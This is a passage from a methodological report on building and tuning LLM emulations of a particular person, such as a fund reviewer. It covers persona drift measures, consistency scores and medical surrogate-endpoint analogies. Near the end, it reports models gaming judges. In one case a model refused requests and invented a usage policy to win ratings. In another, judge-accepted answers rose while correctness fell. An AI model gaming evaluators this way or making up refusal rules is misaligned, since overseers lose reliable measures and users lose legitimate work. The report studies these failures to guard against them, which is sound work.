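where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E turns an answer into an embedding. Repeating the first answer exactly gives a drift of 0.

A small change in this measure of drift can accompany a large change in behaviour. Luo and Laban used the measure to test a format that labels every line of the conversation so far as the model's own or its partner's, so the model is less likely to confuse the two. With GPT-4o-mini playing both parts, the labels lowered drift by only 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. But human annotators found that a speaker had taken on its partner's role in 82% of conversations with the ordinary format and in none with the labels.

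The measure can detect an emulation that starts describing quite different values. Luo and Laban justify it by assuming that a model still following its persona will give similar answers, and that paraphrasing hardly changes an embedding. Even if both assumptions hold, an emulation whose first answer misrepresents the person gets a perfect score by repeating it, and its drift score rises if it corrects the mistake halfway through. Frias found that reversed instructions scored as nearly unchanged, so a reversed answer may too.

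Another weakness of asking an emulation about itself is that its self-description can stay the same while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD in 18-turn conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the high-ADHD personas' ratings of their own symptoms rose by 0.20 points on a 36-point scale. Other models' ratings of their conversation fell by 3.50 points. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found the same pattern, but little drift when scripted questions explicitly called for the persona's traits. A test that keeps asking the emulated reviewer about her standards may therefore miss changes that appear when she is just reviewing proposals.

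#### Comparing self-descriptions with choices

A diagnostic from November 2026 partly addresses this problem by comparing a persona's self-description with its behaviour. Zhang, Tan and colleagues designed it for simulated users whose real personalities nobody has recorded, and describe it in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. The persona answers an 18-item questionnaire on six traits, such as assertiveness and intellectual curiosity. It then chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations, where each option has a preset score, and writes 18 open answers, which a model judge rates. Consistency is the correlation between the self-description and the behaviour across the six traits.

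This can catch an emulation that claims to be assertive but gives way in every situation, though not one that describes itself as lenient and acts leniently when the original is strict. Correlation ignores a constant shift, so Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter measure that penalises it, which gives lower values.

They tested the diagnostic on 75 well-known people and fictional characters whose personalities an online community had rated. The table shows average correlations for the personas' behaviour, with the range across four models.

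| Information given to the model | Correlation with its self-description | Correlation with community ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Name and personality ratings | 0.89–0.93 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Name only | 0.83–0.88 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Encyclopedia text | 0.79–0.84 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Description based on dialogue | 0.79–0.82 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Raw dialogue | 0.65–0.78 | 0.47–0.55 |

Both columns rank the methods in much the same order, which is evidence for the diagnostic, at least for choosing among ways of building many personas. The link was weaker for individual personas, with a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.44 between how well a persona matched its self-description and how well it matched the community's ratings.

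The self-descriptions were also least accurate when the model had the least information. Their correlation with the community ratings was 0.95 when the prompt stated those ratings, but about 0.30 when the model had only dialogue or a description based on it. Personas built from dialogue still behaved much as they described themselves.

Personas built from written profiles were generally more consistent than those built from raw dialogue. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a profile may make relevant information easier to use, or may discard individual detail and leave a simpler character that is easier to play. Discarding detail would make an emulation steadier but less faithful. For example, a one-page profile of the reviewer that leaves out her exceptions would be easier to follow than 20 years of her reviews, and the emulation would score better on every check against that profile.

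### The outcomes in recent drift tests

Recent tests of interventions against drift have not measured agreement with real people's decisions. In the September 2026 experiment by Leins and colleagues, symptom-specific instructions slowed the decline by 87%, but the target for each simulated student was its own first rating. If a student began with too few symptoms, the instructions would have kept it that way. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "stability is not validity".

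Intervening only when the symptom score had moved a little over four points from its starting value showed no overall advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. With the two standard prompts, it also led to more interventions, with a median of four or five per conversation compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The benefit of a reminder also faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores changed by less than one point on average between ratings when the model received a reminder or the full persona in between. They fell by about five points when it received neither, although that figure includes the initial decline before any intervention. A builder who tests an emulation only right after each reminder will therefore overestimate how well the anchor works.

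Ding and colleagues compared the models in *CONTEXTECHO* with their usual assistant manner. They copied a long coding session at 12 points, asked each copy questions such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the session. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge rated from 0 to 3 how much each reply sounded like an assistant, and

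drift gap = average rating after filler − average rating after the real session

A model counted as having drifted if it named a favourite language. This standard is backwards for an emulated researcher, who is supposed to have preferences. The short exchange that restored the models' usual manner would also damage an emulation, because it describes the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences.

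Across 57 sessions, the main judge gave an average gap of 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed about its size and even its direction. Their rankings of the models varied less. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points, GPT-6 was near zero, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

In a coding task, the history of a long session helped models supply the right details for the next tool call. It helped mainly when it concerned the same task, and Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to information such as file paths and error messages, not to drift. A long session can therefore change a model's manner while also giving it information that should change its answers.

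### When the original would change too

The person being emulated would also learn during a long session. If the reviewer reads about a failed replication in the afternoon, she may reject a follow-up study she would have funded that morning. An emulation that still funds the study is consistent, but it no longer represents her accurately. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly warned that their training treats identity as fixed. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that simulated people should revise their positions when key assumptions change, though they need not be perfectly consistent, because real people aren't.

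Models don't yet reliably reproduce how individuals change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models simulated each person, using the same comments and a profile that included the person's actual starting view.

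On a five-point scale, the models' predictions of people's final views were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. GPT-5 Mini's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, leaving a net error of 0.01 points, but its predictions for individuals were still off by 0.82 points on average. The models changed position more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Without the participants' real starting views, none of the models simulated the changes faithfully, and adding demographics and personality made no consistent difference. A builder should therefore establish the person's starting position on each case before testing how the emulation responds to new evidence.

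Emulations can also be too stubborn. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, considering the opposing view affected emulations less than it affected the people they were based on, although the two groups saw slightly different wording. Because an emulation can be too stubborn or too flexible, a builder can't rely on always adjusting it in the same direction.

Group discussion adds further pressure to agree. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected private opinions from 2,788 Americans before and after discussions in groups of four. Emulations of the same people, given their demographics and initial opinions, converged much more than the real groups. Fine-tuning on human discussions reduced the convergence, but the emulations' opinions still did not change the way the people's did.

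One way to control such changes is to require evidence for them. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) describes a system that changes a persona's lasting beliefs only when the evidence meets preset standards, and that records each version. A demonstration on all 141 episodes of the series *Young Sheldon* showed that the system's parts worked together, but it didn't show that a real person would have made the same changes. For an emulated researcher, the record would help a builder trace a changed verdict to its cause, but the standards would have to match how much evidence that researcher needs to change their mind.

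### Telling justified change from drift

To separate the two, the builder can give the original the same evidence and ask for a new decision. If the emulation and the original began with the same verdict on a yes/no case, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Emulation keeps its verdict | Emulation changes its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original keeps her verdict | Faithful steadiness | Drift |
| Original changes her verdict | Missed change | Justified change |

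Suppose the builder asks two emulations of the fund reviewer to decide ten cases early in a session, ten midway and ten late. The reviewer has already decided all 30 herself. Before the late cases, the emulations read about the failed replication. The reviewer reads the same material, decides the late cases again and changes three of her ten verdicts.

| Cases in agreement | Flexible emulation | Heavily anchored emulation |
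|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Midway | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Late, compared with her old verdicts | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Late, compared with her new verdicts | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The flexible emulation appears to drift and the heavily anchored one appears stable when both are compared with her old verdicts. Comparing them with her new verdicts shows that the flexible emulation followed her changes and the anchored one missed them. Differences this large could easily be luck with ten cases at each point, so a real test needs more cases.

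Checking at all three points matters because change may come early, as it often did in *CONTEXTECHO*. In the debates between people and models in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), both sides changed their positions less often as the conversation went on, and mostly kept them from turn 21. If testing begins late, an error that has already settled could therefore look like a successful anchor. A style score would not reveal the error, since speakers in Merrill and Srivastava's simulated meetings often became easier to recognise over time.

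The builder can keep other influences out of the comparison in several ways:

- Rotate the cases between positions in different sessions, so that the late cases aren't simply harder.
- Ask about each case in a copy of the session and then discard the copy, as Ding and colleagues did, so that one verdict doesn't influence the next.
- Include late cases that the new evidence doesn't affect. The original will change some of these verdicts too, which shows how much of her change is ordinary inconsistency.
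- Repeat the late cases after an unrelated session of similar length. If the emulation changes the same verdicts there, the new evidence probably wasn't the cause.

A builder can run the last check without involving the original. In *CONTEXTECHO*, unrelated sessions shifted the models' manner about as much as the real one did, which suggests that the particular content mattered little. But even if an emulation changes a verdict only after relevant evidence, that doesn't show that the original would have changed it.

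Chuang and colleagues tested emulations both with the real participants' earlier messages and with messages the emulations had generated themselves. A builder who has a transcript of the reviewer working through a batch of proposals can make the same comparison. If the emulation agrees with her late decisions after reading her transcript but not after its own session, its earlier replies are probably causing the disagreement.

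The original can't sit through thousands of steps of an agent's work, so the builder will usually have to summarize the evidence for her. The summary should contain the documents and results the emulation saw, but not its conclusions, which might persuade her. She should also be rested when she decides, unless the builder wants the emulation to copy how her judgment changes when she is tired.

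## Testing a score before tuning on it

The person being emulated can decide only a limited number of cases, so most builders will want a consistency score for everyday comparisons between settings. Three tests show how far they can rely on that score. The two-by-two test should come first because it needs only a few dozen cases and some short texts. Control emulations take more work, and a comparison across settings requires a larger decision set and many runs of the emulation.

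### The two-by-two test

For each case, someone writes four texts that combine the original's decision or its opposite with the original's style or a neutral one. All four give the same facts at the same length. Suppose the fund reviewer rejected a two-week experiment because both hypotheses predicted the same result:

| | Her decision | The opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her style | "What do we learn? It's two weeks, which is cheap. But both hypotheses predict the same result. Skip it." | "What do we lose? Both hypotheses predict the same result. But it's two weeks, which is cheap. Fund it." |
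| Neutral style | "The experiment would take only two weeks. However, both hypotheses predict the same result, so I recommend rejecting it." | "Both hypotheses predict the same result. However, the experiment would take only two weeks, so I recommend funding it." |

Each text has 19 words. The two texts in a row differ only in the order of the facts and in one or two words. The builder scores every text and averages the results over all the cases. Suppose these are the averages for 40 cases:

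| | Her decision | The opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her style | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Neutral style | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The effect of each factor is the average difference it makes while the other stays fixed:

style effect = [(0.91 − 0.55) + (0.88 − 0.53)] / 2 = 0.355

decision effect = [(0.91 − 0.88) + (0.55 − 0.53)] / 2 = 0.025

Style affects this score about 14 times as much as the decision does. Changing one reply in ten from neutral prose to her style would raise the score by about 0.036, more than any setting could gain by correcting all its decisions.

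A small decision effect can still be useful if it is reliable. The builder can check this by counting the pairs in which the right decision scored higher than the wrong one in the same style. A score with no information about decisions would order between 14 and 26 of the 40 pairs correctly about 95% of the time. A score that orders 38 correctly can help the builder choose between two replies in the same style, but not between replies in different styles.

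#### Writing the texts

The easiest mistake is to let the wording vary with the decision. If the right text is the reviewer's real memo and a colleague writes the wrong one, the score may separate them only because she wrote the first. It is safer to write all four texts from scratch and then compare each with her real memo. The right and wrong texts should be about equally close to it on Frias's measure of shared wording. The first handwritten set in Frias's audit failed a similar check, with averages of 0.72 and 0.52 for texts that should have matched. Frias replaced it with a generated set matched on shared wording, without running any embedding model during the matching. A builder who checks the score while choosing texts can easily select the ones that give the expected result.

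About half the cases should be ones the original person approved. If most are rejections, a score that rises with negative language will seem to track her decisions. The text with the wrong verdict also needs a real argument for that verdict, because a model judge may mark down a text that contradicts itself, whoever it is supposed to sound like.

The original would write the most convincing texts in her own style, but writing them takes time the score is meant to save. A colleague can write them instead, or a language model from a different developer than the judge's. Someone who doesn't know the recorded decisions should then read each text and identify its verdict, and someone who knows her writing should say which texts sound like her.

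A second author should write another set of texts without seeing the first. One writer might make every wrong approval a little too cheerful, and a score adjusted on those texts could come to depend on the cheerfulness. Frias's most promising repair did little better than guessing on separately written texts. A fresh session of a language model wrote those texts, and a different person would have been a stronger check.

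### Control emulations

A score can pass the two-by-two test by favouring sensible decisions, no matter who would make them. To check for this, the builder makes two more emulations with the same model and prompt format. One uses material from a peer who works on similar problems, and the other uses no personal material. All three emulations then answer the same cases.

Suppose the real emulation scores 0.82, the peer's 0.79 and the one with no material 0.61. Her material raised the score by 0.21 and the peer's raised it by 0.18, so six-sevenths of the improvement was not specific to her. The study of 217 AI researchers found similarly small gaps between a researcher's own papers and another author's.

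The builder should also measure how often each of the three agrees with her decisions. If the real emulation agrees with her no more often than the peer's does, a small gap in the score may be accurate, in which case the emulation needs fixing rather than the score. The most informative cases are again the ones where she and the peer disagreed.

A stricter control is an emulation built from the peer's decisions, rewritten in the reviewer's style. If it scores as high as the real emulation, the score reflects her voice. If the judge is a model, a quicker check adapted from the swapped profiles that Li and colleagues used needs no extra emulation. The judge rates the real emulation's replies once against her profile and once against the peer's. If the ratings barely change, the judge is mostly rating general quality.

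### Comparing settings

Tuning is a choice between settings, so what matters is whether the setting with the higher score also has the higher decision agreement. Differences in difficulty between cases can inflate a correlation across single replies, as they did in Landesberg's test, and can even hide a fall in agreement. Suppose a builder adds more of the reviewer's catchphrases to the prompt:

| | Score, easy cases | Agreement, easy cases | Score, hard cases | Agreement, hard cases |
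|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.80 | 90% | 0.60 | 60% |
| More catchphrases | 0.90 | 85% | 0.70 | 55% |

Higher-scoring replies are more often right under either prompt. But the prompt with the higher scores produces replies that agree with her less often on both kinds of case.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines the same problem for companies that use automatic ratings to decide whether to release a change to an AI product. Companies usually check that the ratings agree with human ratings of single outputs. Schultzberg argues that they also need to know whether past changes that raised the ratings improved the outcome they care about, such as how many customer problems the product solved.

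#### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

The idea comes from medicine, where a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes too long to observe, such as survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates in breast cancer. One is whether any tumour remains after drug treatment before surgery. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining tumour had less than half the risk of later relapse or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet a drug's effect on whether any tumour remained explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death (R² = 0.03).

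The other surrogate, survival without a return of the disease, worked well. In eight trials of treatments for one type of breast cancer, the treatments' effect on this measure explained 85% of the variation in their effect on overall survival. So a surrogate can be good enough to use, but an association across patients can't show that it is. Patients with milder disease tend to do better on both measures whatever the treatment, much as an emulation does better on easy proposals. According to Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, Britain's health-technology agency, NICE, also considers such an association insufficient by itself.

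In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* gives it as four criteria:

- the treatment affects the outcome;
- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the outcome depends on the surrogate;
- once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

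For an emulation, the fourth criterion requires replies with the same score to be equally likely to be right under any setting. This is very demanding, and Buyse and colleagues note that the criteria have not led to convincing claims about actual surrogates. Meeting them wouldn't be enough for tuning either. Schultzberg proves that a measure can satisfy Prentice's conditions within every change and yet have no relation to the outcome across changes. The reverse is also possible.

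#### CAST and the surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. But nobody knew whether drugs that suppressed these beats reduced the risk, as the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) said.

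CAST randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their premature beats, so the treatment was working as measured by the surrogate. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, which 755 patients took while 743 took a placebo. The trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs. The drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off more dangerous rhythms in damaged tissue with a poor blood supply.

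In CAST and its follow-up trial, patients whose premature heartbeats were easy to suppress had about a 40% lower risk of cardiac arrest or death from an arrhythmia than patients whose premature heartbeats were hard to suppress. Easy suppression was therefore a sign of a healthier patient, even though two of the drugs used to suppress the beats raised the death rate. Similarly, a high consistency score could be a sign of an easy case, and a change that raises the score could still make the emulation's decisions worse.

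#### Where the analogy holds

The strongest parallel is that a change can affect the outcome other than through its effect on the surrogate. The CAST drugs suppressed premature beats but also slowed the heart's electrical signals. In the earlier hypothetical trade-off, style excerpts raised the score but left less room for decision records.

Buyse and colleagues also point out that doctors who see that a tumour remains may give stronger treatment afterwards, so patients' survival can be equally good on a drug that did poorly on the surrogate. An emulation system that inserts a reminder whenever the score drops could hide differences between settings in the same way. The builder should either switch off such corrections during the comparison or count them as part of the setting.

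A builder also has a big advantage over a doctor, because every setting can answer the same case in a fresh session, while a patient can't take both the drug and the placebo over the same ten months. The builder can therefore check directly what medical researchers have to estimate under assumptions. Weir and Taylor describe principal stratification, a way to estimate whether outcomes would differ between treatments for patients whose surrogate would be the same under either one. A builder can collect the cases on which two settings got nearly the same score and compare their decisions. If one setting is right more often on those cases, it has improved the decisions in some way that the score doesn't measure.

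Tuning can involve far more searching than this analogy suggests. Researchers test a few drugs against a surrogate, while an automatic optimiser can try thousands of prompts and keep whichever scores highest. A score that is good enough for comparing a few settings may therefore fail as a tuning target.

#### Running the comparison

The builder should choose settings that differ in the ways tuning will change them, including some chosen for their extreme scores. With ten settings, an observed correlation of 0.6 between score and agreement is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 settings, the range is about 0.31 to 0.79. Extra settings require no more of the original's time, because the same recorded decisions can be used to test them all.

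The score and the agreement should come from separate cases. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated cancer-screening trials that used the number of cancers found at an advanced stage as a surrogate for deaths. Across trials, screening's effects on the surrogate and on deaths had a correlation of 0.61 when screening saved lives entirely by finding cancers earlier, and still 0.41 when it reduced advanced diagnoses but saved nobody. Both measures came from the same people, so a group that happened to have fewer advanced cancers also had fewer deaths. If an emulation's score and agreement come from the same replies, chance can raise both.

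Sasieni and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning and a series of smaller tests are better evidence than correlation across trials. Cancer screening has fewer than 60 suitable trials, many of them old, while someone building an emulation can create 60 settings and measure them all on separate cases. The correlation is therefore more useful for emulations than for screening, but the builder still needs the two-by-two test and the control emulations to help explain it.

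Measurement error has the opposite effect and hides real relationships. Suppose true agreement averages around 70% and varies between settings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the builder measures agreement on 100 cases per setting, each measurement has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as roughly 0.44 even if the consistency score were perfectly precise. Using the same 100 cases for every setting reduces the error when comparing settings, because a hard case then affects them all.

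Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes where the score is unrelated to the outcome within each group, but R² is 0.81 when the groups are pooled. A builder could cause this by mixing prompts for an old model with prompts for a new one. If the new model does better on both the score and the outcome, the pooled correlation will be high even if higher-scoring prompts are no better for either model. The builder should therefore decide which changes belong together before looking at the results.

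A model judge adds an error that testing more cases won't remove. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a judge correctly labels 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. A change to the product raises the true share of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge now correctly labels only 87% of the good ones. As a result, the share it rates as good falls by 0.25 points. An anchor that put correct decisions into less familiar prose could have this effect, so someone should check a sample of the judge's verdicts under each setting.

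### What each result permits

| Result | Reasonable use of the score |
|---|---|
| It separates the real emulation from the one with no material | Drift alarm |
| It also ranks right decisions above wrong ones in both authors' texts, and separates the real emulation from the peer's | Tie-breaker |
| Settings with higher scores also agree more with the original on separate cases | Tuning target, for the kinds of change and range of scores tested |

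The score can be used as a drift alarm. A sudden fall can show that the emulation has lost its voice, perhaps because the software has dropped the persona text, and is a good reason to check its decisions. But a steady score is no evidence that the decisions are steady, especially if the score failed the two-by-two test.

A developer can use the score to break ties between settings whose measured agreement is too close to separate, such as 74% and 73% on 100 cases. One tie-break can do little harm, because testing on the decision set has already ruled out the clearly worse settings. But fifty tie-breaks in a row amount to tuning on the score, and the small losses can add up.

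A tuning target needs much stronger evidence. Schultzberg works out a rule that accepts or rejects a change on its score alone only if the risk of being wrong is at most 10%, and sends every other change to a direct test. In an invented example, true changes in the score explain 60% of the variation in the outcome. Even with a score that good, the rule accepts 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so the other 80% still need a direct test.

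The rule was even stricter with real data. Schultzberg applied it to 183 experiments with news headlines, using a model judge's rating of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The effect on this rating explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. For the rule to accept a headline without a test, the headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

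A score that fails the two-by-two test can still pass the comparison across settings if every change in the comparison happened to improve voice and judgment together. Such a score is risky to tune on because the builder may find a change that improves only the voice, and the score could then rise without better decisions. Li and colleagues' three-part score is also unproven as a target, because they did not use it as a training reward.

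### When a pass expires

Passing the test shows only that the score works for outputs like those tested, which is why the pilot in the invented trade-off misled the builder. The builder should record the highest average score in the comparison and repeat the comparison when tuning produces a higher average. Because some scores have a ceiling, the builder should also track simple features such as reply length and the frequency of catchphrases, which can keep changing after the score has stopped rising.

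A score needs retesting when the emulation is changed in a new way, even if its values stay in the old range. In an early analysis of ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in their effect on survival. Buyse and colleagues report that the figure was 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials, and suggest that better treatments after progression may have weakened the link. Switching an emulation to a new underlying model, or moving from prompt edits to fine-tuning, could weaken a score's link to decisions just as much.

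Sasieni and colleagues give an extreme example. If screening works, trials with higher attendance will prevent more deaths, so attendance will look like an excellent surrogate. Then a new trial achieves excellent attendance, but the clinics are so overloaded that nobody gets a diagnosis any sooner, and screening saves no one. The number of past reviews an emulation retrieves could fail as a measure in the same way. It might track agreement closely until the search software is changed and starts returning irrelevant reviews.

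Relying on the score also removes the evidence that would reveal such a failure. Once a builder accepts high-scoring changes without checking decisions, they measure agreement only for changes with inconclusive scores. Schultzberg recommends testing a random sample of the changes that the rule would accept. The sample must be random because a builder who checks only suspicious changes will miss those that clearly raised the score but made the decisions worse.

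## Tuning the anchoring and deciding when to stop

A score that has passed those tests can still fail on the next setting the builder tries. The builder should therefore choose between settings by their decision agreement, and use the score only for quick checks in between. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the decision set into tuning, checking and final parts.
2. Set a minimum for style, if users need the original's voice.
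3. Reduce every output to its choice and reasons before scoring it.
4. Tune in small steps, beginning with the gentlest method, and measure agreement on the checking part after each one.
5. Stop according to rules written down beforehand, and keep the setting with the highest agreement among those that meet the style minimum.
6. Test that setting once on the final part.

### Dividing the decisions

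The builder can use the tuning part freely, for example by reading the emulation's mistakes on it, copying its cases into the prompt, or training on them. The checking part is only for comparing settings. It is best to look only at its totals, because anyone who reads the individual mistakes will be tempted to fix those cases.

The final part is needed because the winner of a comparison usually looks better than it is. Suppose 20 settings would each agree with the fund reviewer on 70% of proposals in the long run, and any two of them differ in outcome on a fifth of cases. On 200 checking cases, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, purely by luck. Running the winner once on the final part removes this bias. If the builder dislikes the result and goes back to tuning, the final part becomes checking material, and the next test will need new decisions.

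The checking part should usually be the largest, because settings tend to differ only slightly. Sealed decisions belong in the final part, where a leak would do the most damage. Different versions of one proposal should stay in the same part.

The same division works for tuning a judge. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a judge's prompt using about 125 labelled code changes and picks the final prompt using a separate set. It pairs every new reason to fail a change with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't end up rejecting everything. An emulated reviewer needs a similar balance, because adding a rule after each wrong approval will make it stricter every round.

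### A minimum for style

If a builder adds style and agreement into one score, better style can hide worse decisions. Requiring a minimum style score instead avoids this, because style above the minimum gets no extra credit. The builder can set the minimum at the style score that nine in ten of the reviewer's own held-out memos exceed. An emulation that only sorts proposals for a colleague may not need a minimum.

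When the prompt has too little room for both voice and judgment, the builder can also split them into two prompts. The first, filled with decision records, produces a verdict and reasons in plain prose. The second rewrites the result in the reviewer's style, and the builder checks that the verdict and reasons haven't changed.

### Scoring the choice and the reasons

A separate model strips out the style by filling in a short form for each output, with the verdict, any conditions and the main reasons in neutral words. It shouldn't be shown the reviewer's verdict, or it may read that verdict into a vague output. An output without a clear verdict counts as a miss. The builder compares the verdict on the form directly with the recorded one, and a judge compares the reasons with a checklist of the reviewer's reasons. HumanLM's reward for stances was a step in this direction, though its judge still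 read free text. Someone should read a sample of full outputs to check that the forms are accurate.

If tuning uses a judge, testing should use a different one. Even that may not be enough, because a model in an experiment by Liu and colleagues learned to fool several judges. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added a note calling the refusal appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, these replies beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on creative writing. A form with a space for the verdict would have exposed the trick, because a refusal contains no verdict.

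### Adding pressure in steps

The builder should first make repairs, such as restoring missing persona text, then add decision records, and only then try editing the prompt, selecting among several outputs, and fine-tuning. Each step should be easy to undo.

How often to measure depends partly on the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, using rewards from a judge that couldn't see the correct answers, and measured true accuracy every five to ten training steps. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Even a strong judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

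With the weakest judges, the smaller model needed only about 20 steps before the judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. With the strongest judge, this took about 190 steps, and accuracy stayed level. A builder using a weak judge and measuring agreement every 100 steps would have missed the whole change.

Wang also repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve even then. A builder whose fine-tuning isn't working can run the same control by rewarding agreement with the tuning decisions instead of a high score from the judge.

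### An invented run

Suppose the builder of the emulated fund reviewer starts without an anchor and makes three additions in turn, testing each setting on the same 200 checking cases:

| Setting | Consistency score | Decision agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Decision records re-inserted | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Style excerpts added | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning on a judge | 0.95 | 0.61 |

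The builder should keep the decision records and drop the later additions, because the emulation agrees with the reviewer most often at that setting and its score would pass a style minimum of 0.70. Someone who looked only at the score would have chosen the fine-tuned emulation, which agrees with the reviewer about as often as the one with no anchor.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.68 does not prove that the style excerpts harmed the decisions. If the two settings differ in outcome on 40 of the 200 cases, one was right on 22 of them and the other on 18, which could easily be luck. The 95% interval runs from the excerpts lowering agreement by 8 points to raising it by 4, so they could still be harmful. If users needed a score of at least 0.80 and a possible 8-point loss in agreement was tolerable, the builder could reasonably accept the excerpts.

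The nine-point fall from decision records to fine-tuning is much harder to attribute to chance, with an interval of about 3 to 15 points. The evidence for the eight-point gain from adding the decision records is weaker. If each pair of settings differs on 40 cases, that gain has a p-value of 0.011 on its own. But the four settings make six possible comparisons, and the software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for all of them, including those a user might not report. Holm's method, one of its corrections, raises the p-value to 0.057. A builder who cares mainly about one comparison should name it before seeing the results.

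### How many decisions a comparison needs

When two settings answer the same cases, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for such comparisons, uses exactly those cases. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives the usual formula for the number of cases:

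n = [z₁√p + z₂√(p − d²)]² / d²

Here d is the true difference in agreement, and p is the share of cases whose outcome changes between the settings. For a test at the 5% level z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference z₂ is 0.84. With a difference of 8 points and 20% of cases changing outcome,

n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.0064)]² / 0.0064 ≈ 243

The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

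| True difference in agreement | Decisions needed if 20% of outcomes change |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 68 |
| 10 points | 155 |
| 8 points | 243 |
| 5 points | 626 |
| 2 points | about 3,900 |

With only 50 decisions, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a real gain of 8 points would often go undetected.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula, which gives 238 for the same case. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the paired calculation typically gave a sample size less than half that of a calculation that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Kotawala also warns that a shortcut for adapting unpaired calculators to paired data gives about half the correct number, such as 515 instead of 1,028, with three of the five formulas and tools examined.

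Ten runs on each of 50 proposals produce 500 outputs, but there are still only 50 reviewer decisions to compare them with. The builder should average the runs for each proposal, or use a method that resamples proposals rather than individual runs.

For yes/no verdicts, the builder can save most of the reviewer's time by asking her only about proposals on which two settings disagree. If both give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so her answer can't affect the difference between them. For example, if the builder runs both settings on 243 undecided proposals and they disagree on 20%, she has only 49 decisions to make. She shouldn't know which setting gave which verdict. Her decisions show which setting is better, but not how often either one agrees with her overall.

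### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few real decisions

A model judge can rate thousands of outputs that the original will never have time to check. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real decisions to correct the average of those ratings. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the basic formula for an average, which in this case is:

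corrected agreement = judge's average on all outputs + average of (truth − judge's rating) on the checked outputs

Suppose a judge estimates that 90% of an emulation's 2,000 verdicts match what the fund reviewer would decide. The reviewer has decided a random sample of 200 of these cases. On that sample, the judge estimates 91% agreement, but the actual rate is 66%. The judge overestimates agreement by 25 points, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 verdicts is 0.90 + (0.66 − 0.91) = 0.65.

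The correction removes the judge's bias but adds little precision in this example. The 200 decisions alone give an estimate of 66% with a margin of 6.6 points. If the judge never rejects a correct verdict, the combined estimate has a margin of 6.1 points. If it also rejects a fair number of correct verdicts, the combined margin can be wider than 6.6 points. Giving the judge's ratings less weight can prevent that, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight.

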